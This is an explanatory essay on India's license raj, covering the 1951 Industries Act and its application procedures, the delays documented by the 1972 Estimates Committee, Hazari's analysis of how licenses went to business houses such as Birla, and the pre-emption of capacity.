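# India's License Raj and the Rents Created by Industrial and Import Licensing

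## What the license raj was and how it ended

The license raj was the system of government permits that controlled Indian industry and imports from 1951 to 1991. A private firm needed an industrial license from the central government to set up a plant, expand it substantially, make a new article in it or move it. It also needed an import license to bring in machinery, components or materials, and each license covered a stated value of specified goods. The politician C. Rajagopalachari, who opposed the controls, coined the phrase as a play on the British Raj, "raj" being Hindi for "rule". The government abolished most industrial licensing in July 1991, during a balance-of-payments crisis.

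Economists who write about the system use a few terms repeatedly. A rent is income above what is needed to keep a resource in its present use. If a homeowner near a stadium would let a parking space for 100 rupees but gets 500 on match day, the rent is 400. Rent-seeking means spending resources to obtain a rent instead of to produce something. People who queue all night for underpriced concert tickets to resell are rent-seeking, because their queuing adds no seats to the hall. An incumbent is a firm already operating in an industry, like the only bakery on a street where a second baker wants to open.

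Permits create rents when the government issues fewer of them than firms want. Permit holders sell at a price that the shortage keeps high, which gives other firms a reason to spend money on getting permits. Incumbents also gain whenever the government refuses a newcomer a permit.

### The laws and what each controlled

The British administration introduced import control, the older half of the licensing system, as a war measure in 1940. The Imports and Exports (Control) Act of 1947 continued it in peacetime and let the central government prohibit or restrict the import or export of any goods.

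The main statute for industry was the Industries (Development and Regulation) Act, 1951, which came into force on 8 May 1952. It covers "scheduled" industries, those listed at the end of the Act under what are now 38 headings. They range from iron and steel to razor blades, hurricane lanterns and zip fasteners. Pressure cookers, cutlery and steel furniture were added as late as 1978. The Act applies to factories in these industries with at least 50 workers if they use power, or at least 100 if they do not.

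Owners of existing plants had to register them. Section 11 of the Act requires a license for a new plant, section 11A for a "new article", and section 13 for a "substantial expansion" or a change of location. The government can attach conditions to a license, including the plant's location and minimum size. It can also investigate a firm, fix prices, decide who receives scarce goods, and take over the management of a badly run plant.

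Some of the definitions are very broad. A "new article" includes anything that will bear a trade mark or patent the factory did not use when it got its license, so a new brand could require fresh permission. "Substantial expansion" has no numerical threshold, and section 23 makes the government's opinion on the question final. The Estimates Committee of the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, asked the government to define the term as a percentage in two reports and again in *Industrial Licensing* (1972). The ministry replied that it was still considering the matter.

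The Industrial Policy Resolution of 1956 set out which industries private firms could enter. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru presented it to Parliament on 30 April in a *Statement on Industrial Policy of Government* (1956). Schedule A listed 17 industries, including steel, coal, heavy electrical plant, aircraft and electricity, in which only the state would set up new units. Schedule B listed another 12, including machine tools, fertilizers and essential drugs, in which the state would take the lead and private firms could add to its effort. All other industries were left to private enterprise, subject to licensing under the 1951 Act. These divisions were not rigid, since the resolution allowed the state to enter any industry and let existing private plants in Schedule A industries expand.

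Later laws added controls on large, dominant and foreign-owned firms. The Monopolies and Restrictive Trade Practices Act of 1969, in force from June 1970, applied to companies that had assets of at least 20 crore (200 million) rupees, alone or together with connected companies, and to smaller firms that dominated their market. These companies needed government approval, in addition to the industrial license, before they could expand, start a new undertaking, merge or take over another firm. The Foreign Exchange Regulation Act of 1973 governed dealings in foreign currency and required most foreign-owned companies to reduce their foreign shareholding to 40 percent. IBM and Coca-Cola left India in 1977–78 rather than comply.

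Under small-scale reservation, which began in 1967, the government set certain products aside for small producers, keeping larger firms out. The list grew from 47 items to 128 by 1972 and passed 800 in the 1980s. In 1972 the Estimates Committee recorded that a small unit was one with no more than 7.5 lakh rupees of plant and machinery. A larger firm could get a license for a reserved product only if it undertook to export at least 75 percent of the output.

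### One firm's route to a plant

Suppose that in 1972 a family firm with no links to a big business group wants to make typewriters. The plant will use electric power, employ 60 people and cost 80 lakh rupees. The firm will spend 50 lakh of that on machinery, including 20 lakh on machines from Germany.

A firm that plans to make typewriters first has to work out whether it needs an industrial license. The Act covers its plant because typewriters are on the schedule and a plant with 60 workers and power counts as a factory. Since 1970 the government has exempted most new plants with fixed assets below one crore rupees (100 lakh), but not if their imported machinery costs more than five lakh or a tenth of the fixed assets, whichever is higher. This firm has fixed assets of 80 lakh, so its limit is eight lakh. It must apply for a license because its German machines cost 20 lakh.

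The Estimates Committee's report described the licensing procedure stage by stage. The Ministry of Industrial Development received and processed each application, and a Licensing Committee considered it. Applicants that belonged to one of the large groups also needed clearance under the Monopolies Act, and certain other cases went to a committee of the cabinet. If the answer was favorable, the firm received a letter of intent, which was a conditional promise of a license. The government had introduced these letters in 1964 to speed up decisions.

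The firm must then meet the conditions. If the German supplier is to provide designs or know-how as well as machines, the government must approve the collaboration agreement. It must separately clear the import of the capital goods. Some cases require other clearances. Only then can the firm ask the ministry to convert the letter of intent into an industrial license. The firm still needs an import license to bring in the machines, and once production starts it will need more import licenses for any parts and materials it buys abroad. Official inquiries found long delays in this process.

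The firm still had to deal with the ministry after the plant opened. It could raise output by up to 25 percent above its licensed capacity without a new license, provided that it installed no new machinery beyond minor Indian-made balancing equipment, spent no extra foreign exchange and made no new demand on scarce materials. It could also start making calculating machines, a separate item on the schedule, if it kept the new line within 25 percent of capacity by value, used the same technological process and spent no foreign exchange at all. Otherwise it had to apply again. The government could also revoke a license if the holder failed, without reasonable cause, to take "effective steps" in time.

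### The case for licensing in 1951

The ministers who introduced the 1951 Act argued that India had little capital and foreign exchange, and that a factory using them for something trivial left less for something urgent. "We are lacking in resources," the commerce and industry minister, Harekrushna Mahtab, told Parliament, and he called this the very reason for licensing. The government also wanted to steer private investment toward the priorities of the Five Year Plans, bring industry to more regions, prevent wealth from concentrating in a few hands, and protect small producers from larger ones.

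The legal scholar Rashmi Venkatesan collected these statements in The India Forum's *The Political Necessity of the Licence-Permit Raj* (2023). She argues that licensing was more a project of state-building than of socialism. The new state had absorbed over 500 princely states and had just been through Partition, and its authority over the economy was not yet secure. A law that placed important industries under central control helped establish that authority. Mahtab presented regulation as a middle course between a free economy and nationalization, which the government could not have afforded because the constitution required it to pay compensation. The colonial administration had already accepted licensing in principle in its 1945 industrial policy statement, before the Nehru government took office.

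Industrialists mostly accepted the bill. Homi Modi, a businessman associated with the Tata group, told the legislature in 1949 that industrialists generally agreed with its principle. The government consulted Modi on the drafting, and industrialists sat on both of the select committees that revised the bill. In Venkatesan's account, they believed that growth depended on state support, that this support would come with regulation, and that it was better to help write the rules than to have them imposed. They also hoped that taking part would protect them from socialists and communists who wanted to go further.

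Business won some concessions. The select committee that reported to the Parliament of India (1950) limited the government's power to take over a plant to cases where a full investigation had proven mismanagement. But a 1953 amendment widened this power, and a 1971 amendment allowed the government to act without an investigation in some circumstances. Historians still dispute how willingly business accepted regulation. The sociologist Vivek Chibber argues that firms welcomed protection from foreign competition but resisted the discipline that was supposed to come with it.

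According to Venkatesan, the government granted 1,142 of the 1,440 license applications made between 1951 and 1955, or 79 percent. Venkatesan uses the figure to argue against the view that licensing held industry back from the start. It shows that most applications succeeded, but it is weaker evidence of how much the system held back, because it leaves out firms that never applied. It also stops just before the foreign exchange crisis of 1956–57, after which the government allocated foreign currency much more carefully.

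Her argument about socialism also fits 1951 better than what came later. In December 1954 Parliament adopted a "socialist pattern of society" as its objective, and the 1956 resolution placed private firms under the licensing law as part of a policy to achieve it. The Act needed very little change to serve the new purpose, which lends some support to her description of it as a flexible legal tool.

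### Relaxation and tightening, 1960–1985

The government began to make exceptions to licensing within eight years. In February 1960 it exempted plants with fewer than 100 workers and no more than 10 lakh rupees of fixed assets. In January 1964 it raised the asset limit to 25 lakh, except in coal, textiles, leather, matches and a few food industries. Between 1966 and 1968 it stopped requiring licenses in some industries that needed few imported materials, and it let licensed firms vary their output and product mix by up to 25 percent. The ministry's senior civil servant told the Estimates Committee that the 1966–68 changes were meant to revive industry after the drought of 1965–66.

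The government then tightened licensing for big business. Two official inquiries, by the economist R. K. Hazari in 1966–67 and by a committee under Subimal Dutt in 1969, had criticized how large business groups obtained and used licenses. In February 1970 the government brought the exempted industries back under licensing. It raised the general exemption limit from 25 lakh to one crore, but denied the exemption to the "larger industrial houses" (the official term for big family-controlled groups such as Birla or Tata), to foreign-majority companies and to firms that dominated their markets. These companies now needed a license for a plant of any size. The government expected them to keep mainly to a "core" list of basic industries and to projects above five crore, and to leave the rest to smaller firms.

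In 1970 the government tightened licensing for some firms and loosened it for others, and in places it was less strict than its advisers had recommended. The Dutt Committee had wanted automatic rejection of applications from the larger business houses in the middle range of investment. The government declined, partly because remote areas might then get no industry at all. But the Monopolies Act took effect that year, and the Foreign Exchange Regulation Act followed in 1973. For large or foreign-owned companies, the years from 1970 to 1973 brought the sharpest tightening of policy up to then.

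On 1 January 1972, with industrial growth falling, the government allowed firms in 54 industries to make fuller use of their plant, in many cases by doubling their licensed capacity. The larger houses had to apply to a special task force, which had received eight applications by the middle of March. Members of the Estimates Committee complained about the constant revisions and asked for rules that would hold for at least five years. The ministry's witness answered that no policy could allow for droughts and wars, and that a long-term promise by one government meant little in a democracy because the next could change it. The same witness estimated that a major plant took three or four years to build. The rules could therefore easily change between a firm's application and the plant's opening.

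Policy statements shifted the emphasis again, to a list of priority industries open to large and foreign firms in 1973, to small and cottage industry in 1977, and to competition and modern technology in 1980. The largest change before 1991 came in March 1985, when Rajiv Gandhi's government ended the license requirement for 25 groups of industries. Companies covered by the Monopolies Act or the Foreign Exchange Regulation Act were at first excluded. But that year the government also raised the Monopolies Act's asset threshold from 20 crore to 100 crore rupees, which exempted many medium-sized groups from the act.

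### The crisis and the statement of July 1991

By the middle of 1991 India had enough foreign exchange for about three weeks of imports. The government pledged gold, devalued the rupee and turned to the International Monetary Fund for a loan. Trade policy changed first. On 4 July, as a minister later told the Parliament of India (1991), the government abolished a substantial volume of import licensing. To save foreign exchange, it also tied imports of many materials and components to a firm's export earnings. The budget aimed to cut the fiscal deficit from 8.4 to 6.5 percent of national output. A statement to the Parliament of India in December 1991 described industrial reform as accompanying these emergency measures.

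The Government of India's *Statement on Industrial Policy* of 24 July 1991 abolished industrial licensing for new plants and expansions, whatever the size of the investment, in all but 18 industries. The exceptions included coal, petroleum products, sugar, alcoholic drinks, cigarettes, motor cars, paper, drugs, defense equipment, explosives and hazardous chemicals. Refrigerators, air conditioners and color televisions also stayed on the list, as "articles of elitist consumption". Firms in other industries now only had to file a memorandum with information about their projects. The government also announced an end to prior approval under the Monopolies Act. *New Forms of Licensing Announced* (India Before 91, 1991), a newspaper report from August 1991, confirmed that the delicensing this time covered large and foreign companies.

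The government described the reform as "continuity with change" and accepted that capital had been scarce and entrepreneurs few in 1956. It argued that Indian business had since matured and that officials could no longer judge investments faster or better than the people making them.

Some controls remained after the July announcement. Small-scale reservation continued until the government removed the last items in 2015. New plants generally had to be at least 25 kilometers outside any city of more than a million people, unless they were non-polluting or in an existing industrial area. A firm like the typewriter maker would no longer have needed an industrial license, but importing machinery would still have been a problem. Its German machines would have been cleared automatically only if foreign shareholders supplied the currency or, from April 1992, if imports made up less than 25 percent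 of the value of its plant and equipment, and its share was 40 percent. The trade reforms of 1992 freed most imports of machinery and materials, but many consumer goods still needed import licenses until 2001.

### What remains of the 1951 Act

Parliament has never repealed the Act. The government shortened the list of industries under compulsory licensing in steps, including a cut from 14 to 9 in 1997–98, according to its Economic Survey for that year. In 2016 Parliament removed drinking alcohol from the schedule. According to Business Standard's *Govt eases licensing norms* (2019), four categories were left by September 2019: tobacco products, defense equipment, hazardous chemicals and industrial explosives.

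The terms have also become easier. In July 2023 the government extended the validity of a new license from three years to fifteen, according to Manupatra's *Streamlining the Procedure for Grant of Industrial Licenses* (2023). Since December 2023, violators of the Act have faced a civil penalty of up to 25 lakh rupees instead of criminal prosecution.

Firms still need an industrial license to compete in defense manufacturing. In a case before the Delhi High Court (2025), a tender was open only to bidders with a valid license from the industry department, but the firm that went to court had its license from the commerce department. According to Business Standard's *DPIIT, commerce department authorised to issue defence industrial licences* (2026), the industry department said in November 2026 that both departments may issue these licenses, the commerce department for special economic zones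 and export-oriented units and the industry department for manufacturers outside the zones.

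## Official records of how applications were processed and delayed

The most detailed official account of how the government handled license applications is the April 1972 report of the Lok Sabha Estimates Committee. In January 1972, the committee questioned civil servants from the ministries involved. It also heard from business associations and asked the ministries for dates and figures. Most of its data come from 1970 and 1971, when the offices were unusually busy. Applications rose from 905 in 1968 to 3,033 in 1970. Many of the additional applications came from plants already operating that had lost their exemption in February 1970 and now needed "carrying-on-business" licenses.

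### From the application form to the Licensing Committee

Under rules dating from 1952, the government had three months to decide on an application. This period restarted if the applicant had to supply more information. Before refusing a license, the government had to let the applicant respond, and it had to give its reasons.

An applicant sent the Ministry of Industrial Development a form with ten extra copies, or eleven if the plant would make more than one product. A special section of the ministry registered the form and sent copies to as many as ten authorities. One was the office responsible for the industry, which could be in a different ministry. The others were the state government's director of industries, the Planning Commission, the finance and foreign trade ministries, the Department of Company Affairs, the government's scientific research council, the commissioner for small-scale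 industries, and one or two technical advisers. For most industries the technical adviser was the Directorate General of Technical Development, which a separate report by the Estimates Committee (1972) traced to a Second World War planning unit.

The section was supposed to send out the copies within three days. It took 7 to 14 days for 11 of the 12 applications that the committee chose at random. A government inquiry had pointed out the same problem in 1963.

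Each authority then had three weeks to comment. The office responsible for the industry collected the comments and wrote a summary for the Licensing Committee, which was supposed to receive it four to six weeks after the application arrived. Under instructions from 1964, the office was not to wait for late comments, except from the technical advisers, who took more than two months in 6 of 11 cases studied. The office could also reject an application itself if the technical adviser agreed, and inform the Licensing Committee afterwards.

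The Licensing Committee was made up of senior officials from about a dozen ministries and agencies and was chaired by the industry ministry's secretary, its top civil servant. It met every two weeks and considered about 45 cases at a time. The papers often ran to 200 pages and reached members only four or five days before the meeting. The committee could only make recommendations; the minister made most of the final decisions, and a cabinet committee decided cases involving large business groups or companies with majority foreign ownership.

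Applicants then waited to hear the result. In the spring and summer of 1971, officials took four to six weeks to circulate the minutes of a meeting. After that, the responsible office took more than a month to write to the applicant in 7 of 10 cases studied, and 165 days in one case. Another applicant got a letter the day after the minutes went out. The secretary told the Estimates Committee that delay at this point was "indefensible".

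### How long applications waited

To measure how long applications took to reach the Licensing Committee, the Estimates Committee examined all 54 licenses and letters of intent that the government issued in one week of May 1971. Fifty had gone through the Licensing Committee, and only one of these had reached it within the prescribed four to six weeks.

| Time from application to Licensing Committee | Number of applications |
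|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 3 |
| 3–6 months | 24 |
| 6–12 months | 19 |
| 12–18 months | 2 |
| More than 18 months | 2 |

The whole decision was supposed to take no more than three months, but 94 percent of these applications took longer than that to reach the committee, and 46 percent took more than six months. A separate study for the ministry in October 1971 found that applications took an average of six months to reach the committee.

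This sample contains only successful applications. Some that officials had refused or were still considering had waited much longer. On 15 November 1971, 3,104 applications were pending, 933 of them for more than a year and 28 for more than three years. Refusals may also have taken longer than approvals, because the applicant had a right to respond first.

The sample could also exaggerate the usual delay. The ministry was working through a backlog in 1971, so old applications probably made up more of a week's output than usual. The figures also include time officials spent waiting for applicants to send missing information, which did not count toward the legal limit. But neither point is likely to explain why only 3 of 50 applications reached the committee within three months.

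### The letter of intent

The Industries Development Procedures Committee devised the letter of intent. The government had set up the committee in September 1963, under the civil servant T. Swaminathan, to find ways to reduce delay. According to The 1991 Project's modern summary, *Final Report of the Industries Development Procedures Committee*, the committee included several industrialists as well as officials.

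The Ministry of Industry's *Final Report of the Industries Development Procedures Committee* (1964) described how firms had to fill in the license application before they had negotiated with machinery suppliers and foreign partners, so many of the details later changed. Negotiating first was difficult because suppliers and partners were reluctant to negotiate with a firm that had no sign of government approval.

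The Swaminathan Committee therefore proposed two applications. The first would be short, and officials would issue a letter of intent within about a month, after a "broad and not too meticulous examination". The letter would have to contain a definite assurance that a license would follow if the firm met the conditions. The firm would send the second application once it had settled the details. In certain "key" industries, officials would then consider the remaining clearances together. The committee thought this impractical in other industries because foreign exchange was so short, so it proposed a three-month limit on each clearance where foreign exchange was not the main obstacle. It also asked the government to reconvene it after a year to check whether the new procedure worked.

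By 1972 the ministry was using the three-month limit for a full license as the limit for the letter of intent, and it often missed even that. The Estimates Committee found that letters had frequently taken a year or more to issue. One business association complained that the procedure postponed decisions and created extra paperwork for both sides. The committee concluded that the letter had become one more step in a long process, but it recommended keeping it, with a target of two to three months. The secretary also wanted to keep it, because foreign companies still would not negotiate seriously with an Indian firm without something in writing from the government.

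Business groups suggested combining some of the stages, but the ministry was concerned that firms would then need to prepare a detailed project report, which was expensive, before they knew whether they could get a license. It thought new entrepreneurs would not want to pay for a report that early, and that only well-organized groups, particularly the larger industrial houses, could afford to. The Estimates Committee proposed letting firms that were ready submit the applications together. This would have saved those firms time, but by the ministry's reasoning, many of them would have been large.

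### The clearances that followed

A letter of intent did not allow a firm to start building. Mehta, an adviser to the Tata group, complained in *Industrial Licensing & Economic Growth in India* that the license itself was "nothing but a permission to begin the search for fresh licences". Mehta was writing for an interested party, but the official description of the procedure is similar.

Officials reviewing a collaboration agreement examined its royalties, fees and foreign shareholding. A Foreign Investment Board had handled the larger cases since 1969. Ministries could approve smaller agreements themselves, but only after the firm had received its letter of intent.

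The next step was importing machinery, or "capital goods". A firm importing more than 7.5 lakh rupees' worth, like the typewriter maker in the earlier example, had to advertise its needs in the Indian Trade Journal and wait 45 days for offers from Indian manufacturers. If it wanted to turn down an offer, the Directorate General examined its reasons. Under an older system, which the advertisements had replaced, applicants collected letters from Indian manufacturers saying they could not supply the machine. The secretary told the committee it was well known that manufacturers sometimes charged for these letters.

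A public company that wanted to issue more than 25 lakh rupees of securities in a year also needed consent from the Controller of Capital Issues. The controller waited until the other main approvals were complete. Companies covered by the Monopolies Act needed clearance under it before they could receive a letter of intent.

The Estimates Committee collected figures on how long each of these clearances took. The figures for the Monopolies Act cover June 1970 to November 1971, and the rest cover 1971.

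| Clearance | Time limit | Cases completed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign collaboration | 90 days | 353 | None within the limit; 60% over six months |
| Capital goods | 60 days | 506 | 4 within two months; about 65% over six months |
| Capital issues | None | 92 | About a quarter over six months |
| Monopolies Act, without a full inquiry | 90 days | 110 | Fewer than 20 within the limit; about half over six months |

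The committee wrote that 90 percent of capital goods cases took more than six months. This appears to be a mistake, since its own breakdown shows that about 65 percent took more than six months and 90 percent took more than four months.

Nobody tracked individual applications through the whole process, but the figures for each stage give a rough estimate of the total wait. Suppose a firm needed a foreign partner and imported machines, and its application moved at the middle speed at each stage. It would have waited at least three months to reach the Licensing Committee, two more for the minutes and the letter, six for the collaboration agreement and six for the machinery, for a total of at least 17 months before it could ask for the actual license. A firm that used only Indian machines and know-how would have avoided most of the later stages.

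The letter of intent lapsed if the firm had not received its license within a year. The government's own delays could therefore force a firm to file another application, this time for an extension, though officials granted the first extensions freely. The ministry could not tell the committee how many letters had led to licenses. From 1968 to 1971 it had issued 1,938 letters and 946 licenses for new or expanded production, but it had no central record that matched them.

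Officials approved nearly all of the Monopolies Act applications, refusing 4 of about 90. The firms that applied therefore lost more from waiting than from being turned down. Like the approval figures for 1951–55, this count leaves out firms that never applied.

### Why it took so long

Applications were delayed partly because offices waited for every opinion before sending a case forward. The government had considered sending each application to the Licensing Committee after two months, with or without the opinions, but decided against it in January 1971. A year later the secretary told the Estimates Committee that the ministry had started doing this. When the ministry checked the facts in the draft report, it corrected the statement to say that the change was still under consideration.

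The industry ministry was answerable to Parliament for licensing, but it had no authority over the other ministries that handled applications. Its secretary had sent them lists of overdue cases, and its minister had written to other ministers. "We can only ask them, cajole them and press them," the secretary said. The only stronger step would have been a complaint to the prime minister. The ministry's lack of authority over others does not explain its own delays. It had 259 applications more than a year old, the most of any ministry or department.

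Many applications waited because the government had not decided on a policy. The Department of Chemicals had 236 applications that were more than a year old, about half of them for nylon. The secretary said some policy decisions there had taken 18 to 24 months. Responsibility for electronics had moved between ministries three times since 1967, and 154 applications had been pending for over a year. Electronics officials also examined whether each product would have a market, because they did not want to spend foreign exchange on plants that might fail. Other applications waited while the government considered whether a state-owned company might make the product instead.

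The committee also wrote that it had been "given the impression" of another cause of delay, a widespread fear among officers that even an honest decision might later lead to endless inquiries and criticism. If so, they had good reason to ask for one more opinion, since a delay was less likely to get them into trouble than an approval that looked bad afterwards. But the evidence is thin, because the committee did not report who gave it this impression or how many cases the fear affected. As a remedy, it suggested appointing officers of the highest integrity and giving them confidence, which would have done little to change the risk an officer took by deciding.

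Officials also blamed applicants for the delays. Many forms were incomplete, and some lacked even the fee receipt number. The secretary explained that most firms applying for carrying-on-business licenses claimed more capacity than they had built, because large companies in particular did not expect another chance to get it licensed. So officials checked orders and bank vouchers and sometimes inspected the plant. These checks were reasonable, but they delayed firms that were already in production and needed the license to get scarce materials. At the start of 1972, 417 of these applications were pending, more than half of them for over a year, although the target was 60 days.

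The Lok Sabha Estimates Committee proposed that the cabinet's economic committee approve the time limits and receive regular reports on overdue cases, so that ministries would take the limits more seriously. The government replied in December 1972 that it had already issued instructions and that the secretary was following up delays. *Action taken by Government on the recommendations contained in the Fifth Report* (1973) rejected this answer because ministries had ignored most of the existing limits and the industry ministry could not enforce them. This was the only one of the 1972 report's 77 recommendations on which the Estimates Committee rejected the government's reply. In October 1973 the ministry issued a press note on streamlining approvals, which the Estimates Committee reprinted the following year.

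### Had the delay fallen to four months?

In January 1972 the secretary said that the ministry used to take two or three years to issue a letter of intent but now took about four months on average. As evidence, the secretary cited the rise in letters issued, from 438 in 1970 to 1,015 in 1971. This increase does not show how long each applicant had waited.

The figures on pending applications fit the claim poorly. Of the 3,104 applications pending in mid-November 1971, 1,132 had arrived before that year and 1,972 during it. The ministry had received only 1,120 applications since the end of June, so at least 852 of the pending ones must have arrived in the first half of 1971. In total, at least 1,984 applications, or 64 percent, had been waiting for four and a half months or more. Several hundred of these were probably for carrying-on-business licenses, which did not involve a letter of intent,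 but excluding them would still leave most of the 1,984.

The secretary's average could still have been correct for the letters the ministry had recently issued. If officials processed simple new applications quickly and set difficult ones aside, the average for completed cases would fall while the old cases kept getting older. The secretary partly acknowledged this, telling the committee that cases reached the Licensing Committee within three to four months unless another ministry had to make a policy decision. The earlier figure of two or three years is also doubtful for the recent past, since only 4 of the 50 applications in the May 1971 sample had taken more than a year to reach the Licensing Committee.

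### Outside review

Firms had no right of appeal against a licensing decision. The secretary argued that they did not need one, because people from outside the government could review any case through the Reviewing Sub-Committee of the Central Advisory Council. Its members came from business associations and labor organizations. Its job was to review all licenses that the government had issued, refused, changed or revoked, and to advise on general principles.

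The body that reviewed licensing decisions seldom met. Its term ran out in 1969, the government did not reappoint it until July 1970, and it held no meetings between July 1969 and June 1971. At the June 1971 meeting it reviewed decisions from April 1969 to March 1970, so some firms had waited more than two years for a review. "We ourselves have been a little remiss," admitted the secretary, who chaired the Licensing Committee and also answered for the government at the review meetings.

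The government could not recall any recent case in which the sub-committee had recommended reversing a decision. The sub-committee could hardly tell whether the decisions were sound, because it met too rarely to examine several thousand of them a year and few applicants knew it existed. The Estimates Committee asked for it to meet every two months and be better publicized.

### What a delay cost the applicant

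A firm would pay to avoid the wait because delay makes a new plant worth less to it. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a plant is worth 20 lakh rupees to its owner, after all costs, if work can start today, and that the interest rate is 10 percent. If the owner has to wait a year and nothing else changes, the plant is worth 20 ÷ 1.1, or about 18.2 lakh, in today's money. The owner would therefore pay up to about 1.8 lakh to avoid the delay. For a 17-month delay, the figure rises to about 2.5 lakh.

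The real loss could be larger if the firm is already paying interest on land it has bought, or if a competitor gets its license first and takes the customers. If the owner waits, the 1.8 lakh is lost and nobody receives it. An official or middleman who can speed up the application can charge for doing so, and then has a reason to keep the normal procedure slow. Existing producers of the same goods also benefit from the delay, because they face one less competitor for another year.

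## Which firms obtained industrial licenses, and how incumbents lobbied

In the 1960s Indian politicians argued about whether the biggest business groups were getting more than their fair share of industrial licenses. Nobody could tell from the published figures, which gave the number of licenses but not how much each applicant planned to invest. In July 1966 the Planning Commission asked R. K. Hazari, an economist at the University of Bombay, to review the system. He submitted an interim report that December and a final one in September 1967.

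### What Hazari counted

Hazari's *Industrial Planning and Licensing Policy* (1967) used the Licensing Committee's agenda papers and minutes from January 1959 to June 1966. It sorted the applications by about 200 products and 99 categories of applicant. The committee approved 5,795 of the roughly 9,400 applications that firms made in this period, or 62 percent.

Business houses run by Marwari families, from a trading community with roots in Rajasthan, received 24 percent of the approved investment. Gujarati houses received 15 percent and foreign companies about 8 percent. Government bodies received 16 percent, but this is an underestimate because most of their larger projects never went to the committee. Maharashtra, West Bengal and Madras, which already had much of India's industry, received 46 percent between them.

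Hazari described his data as "rough indicators of magnitudes, not precise amounts". About 40 percent of the applications gave no investment figure, and the rest gave the applicants' own early estimates for machinery alone. The data leave out industries in which firms could get a license without going to the committee. They also leave out some postponed applications that people above the committee decided "on file", so Hazari's tables would not show any special favors big houses received at that level.

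### Did officials favor the big houses?

Hazari separately listed the 28 Indian business houses that had each applied to invest more than 10 crore rupees. Birla was by far the largest applicant. The table compares these houses with all applicants. Its approval rates and average project sizes are calculated from Hazari's totals.

| | All applicants | The 28 houses | Birla alone |
|---|---|---|---|
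| Applications | about 9,400 | 1,961 | 683 |
| Approvals | 5,795 | 1,233 | 364 |
| Approval rate | 62% | 63% | 53% |
| Approved investment (crore rupees) | 1,945 | 740 | 272 |
| Share of approved investment | 100% | 38% | 14% |
| Average approved project (lakh rupees) | 50 | 89 | 107 |

The 28 houses made 21 percent of the applications and received 21 percent of the approvals, but 38 percent of the approved investment. This was close to the share they had asked for, about 37 percent. Their share of investment was high because they proposed bigger projects, which is why Hazari had chosen these houses. Bigger projects were not easier to get approved. Where the investment was known, the committee approved 74 percent of proposals below 10 lakh rupees and about 69 percent of those between one and five crore.

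Birla's low approval rate lowers the combined rate for the 28 houses. The other 27 had a modest advantage, with an approval rate of 68 percent, compared with 61 percent for applicants outside the 28. Tata had 94 of its 112 applications approved, or 84 percent.

In its 1972 report, the Lok Sabha Estimates Committee wrote that Hazari had found a higher approval ratio for large and medium-sized business groups. The committee took this from Hazari's interim report, which used a different set of groups, including some foreign ones, and compared them only with other private applicants. The interim report had no overall figures for 1961–63. Most of the advantage came from 1959, when these groups made 20 percent of private applications and received 28 percent of the approvals. Their shares were 25 and 27 percent in 1960, and 29 and 30 percent from 1964 to June 1966.

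Approval rates are a weak test of favoritism because some applicants had better proposals than others. Having a foreign partner seems to have greatly improved a proposal's chances. In the years for which Hazari had data on foreign partners, the committee approved 78 percent of proposals that had one and 59 percent of the rest. An official report quoted in the Rajya Sabha (1967), the upper house of Parliament, said that big business could attract foreign partners and that foreign companies were unlikely to work with small firms. Big houses could therefore have had an advantage even if officials treated every application alike. Hazari's table of the 28 houses does not separate proposals with foreign partners, so it is unclear how much of the houses' success those partners explain.

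### How an unused license kept rivals out

Hazari was more worried about what some business houses did with their licenses. He suspected Birla in particular of pre-emption, or obtaining licenses for capacity it did not build so that the government would refuse licenses to rivals.

Pre-emption was possible because officials counted all licensed capacity, whether or not anyone had built it, when deciding if an industry was full. From 1962 the ministry sorted industries into three lists, which it could change every six months. Firms in industries on the "free list" received licenses without going to the Licensing Committee. The committee individually judged applications from firms in industries on the "merit list". Officials refused applications in industries on the "rejection list", also called the banned list, because they considered existing capacity sufficient.

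Suppose the Five Year Plan sets a target of 100,000 tonnes a year for a chemical and officials license 110,000. One group holds licenses for 60,000 tonnes but builds a plant for only 20,000, while other firms build all of their 50,000. India can then make only 70,000 tonnes, but because licensed capacity exceeds the target, the ministry puts the chemical on the banned list and turns newcomers away. If the shortage raises the price by 100 rupees a tonne, the group earns an extra 20 lakh rupees a year on the 20,000 tonnes it makes. It can also build the other 40,000 tonnes of capacity later, when it chooses.

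According to Hazari, officials normally licensed 10 to 25 percent more capacity than the plan target, mostly near the start of a plan period, so a firm that applied later could find its industry closed to new licenses. The government could revoke unused licenses, but it did little to check on them. Even the ministries responsible did not fully know how much investment and foreign currency the outstanding licenses would require.

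Applying early and often was a good strategy. For one product, Birla made 32 applications and received 17 approvals. Hazari accepted that some repetition was unavoidable over seven and a half years, and some of the applications were for different types of license. But he thought so many applications for one product were bound to produce a few approvals. The rest could stay on the waiting list, ahead of new applications from other firms.

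Some of the applicants in the Birla group were barely businesses. Manjushree Industries held licenses or letters of intent for acrylic fiber, bamboo pulp, steel castings and cotton spinning, among other things, but had a share capital of 5,000 rupees and no significant assets. Another company, Bikaner Commercial, obtained a license to make industrial explosives but could not raise the money to build the plant, so it proposed to transfer the license to a tea company under the same management.

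In his interim report, Hazari also tried to measure how many licenses Birla used. The group had made 938 applications between 1957 and June 1966, counting repeats, and the licensing committee had approved 375. Of these, 209 involved imported machinery but did not appear to have reached the Capital Goods Committee, which had to clear such imports. Hazari wrote that "in a rash mood" one might say Birla did not follow up about half of its licenses, but he warned that this could be an overestimate because the Capital Goods Committee had approved 119 Birla proposals that he could not find in the licensing papers.

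Firms also had innocent reasons for not using a license. Foreign currency was so scarce that on 1 January 1964, 251 licensed projects had been waiting more than a year for it. Only 47 of them belonged to large and medium-sized groups. The shortage does not fully explain Birla's 209 cases, since those proposals had apparently not joined the queue for currency, though its length may have deterred the group. Hazari thought it reasonable "to some extent" to infer pre-emption, but he called it an open question whether Birla had actually kept competitors out. He left the matter to a larger inquiry.

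He also recommended changes that would make pre-emption less profitable. He said the government should stop requiring licenses for new plants costing less than one crore rupees, so that nobody could keep small competitors out by holding unused licenses. It should normally give a house only one license for any major product, and a license should lapse if the holder had not made enough progress in two years. He wanted to bar the ten or fifteen largest houses from expanding further in certain traditional industries, but he opposed a complete ban on their growth.

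### The Dutt Committee

Hazari's interim report caused a debate in the Rajya Sabha in May 1967, and the industry minister promised a full inquiry. The government appointed the Industrial Licensing Policy Enquiry Committee that July. The civil servant Subimal Dutt took over as chairman in 1968, and the committee reported in July 1969.

The government asked the committee whether the larger industrial houses had received an undue share of licenses over the previous ten years and, if so, whether this was justified. It also asked whether these houses had used their licenses or had shut others out, and whether government-backed lenders had favored them. Finally, the committee was to assess whether licensing had served the aims of the 1956 policy, such as spreading industry to more regions.

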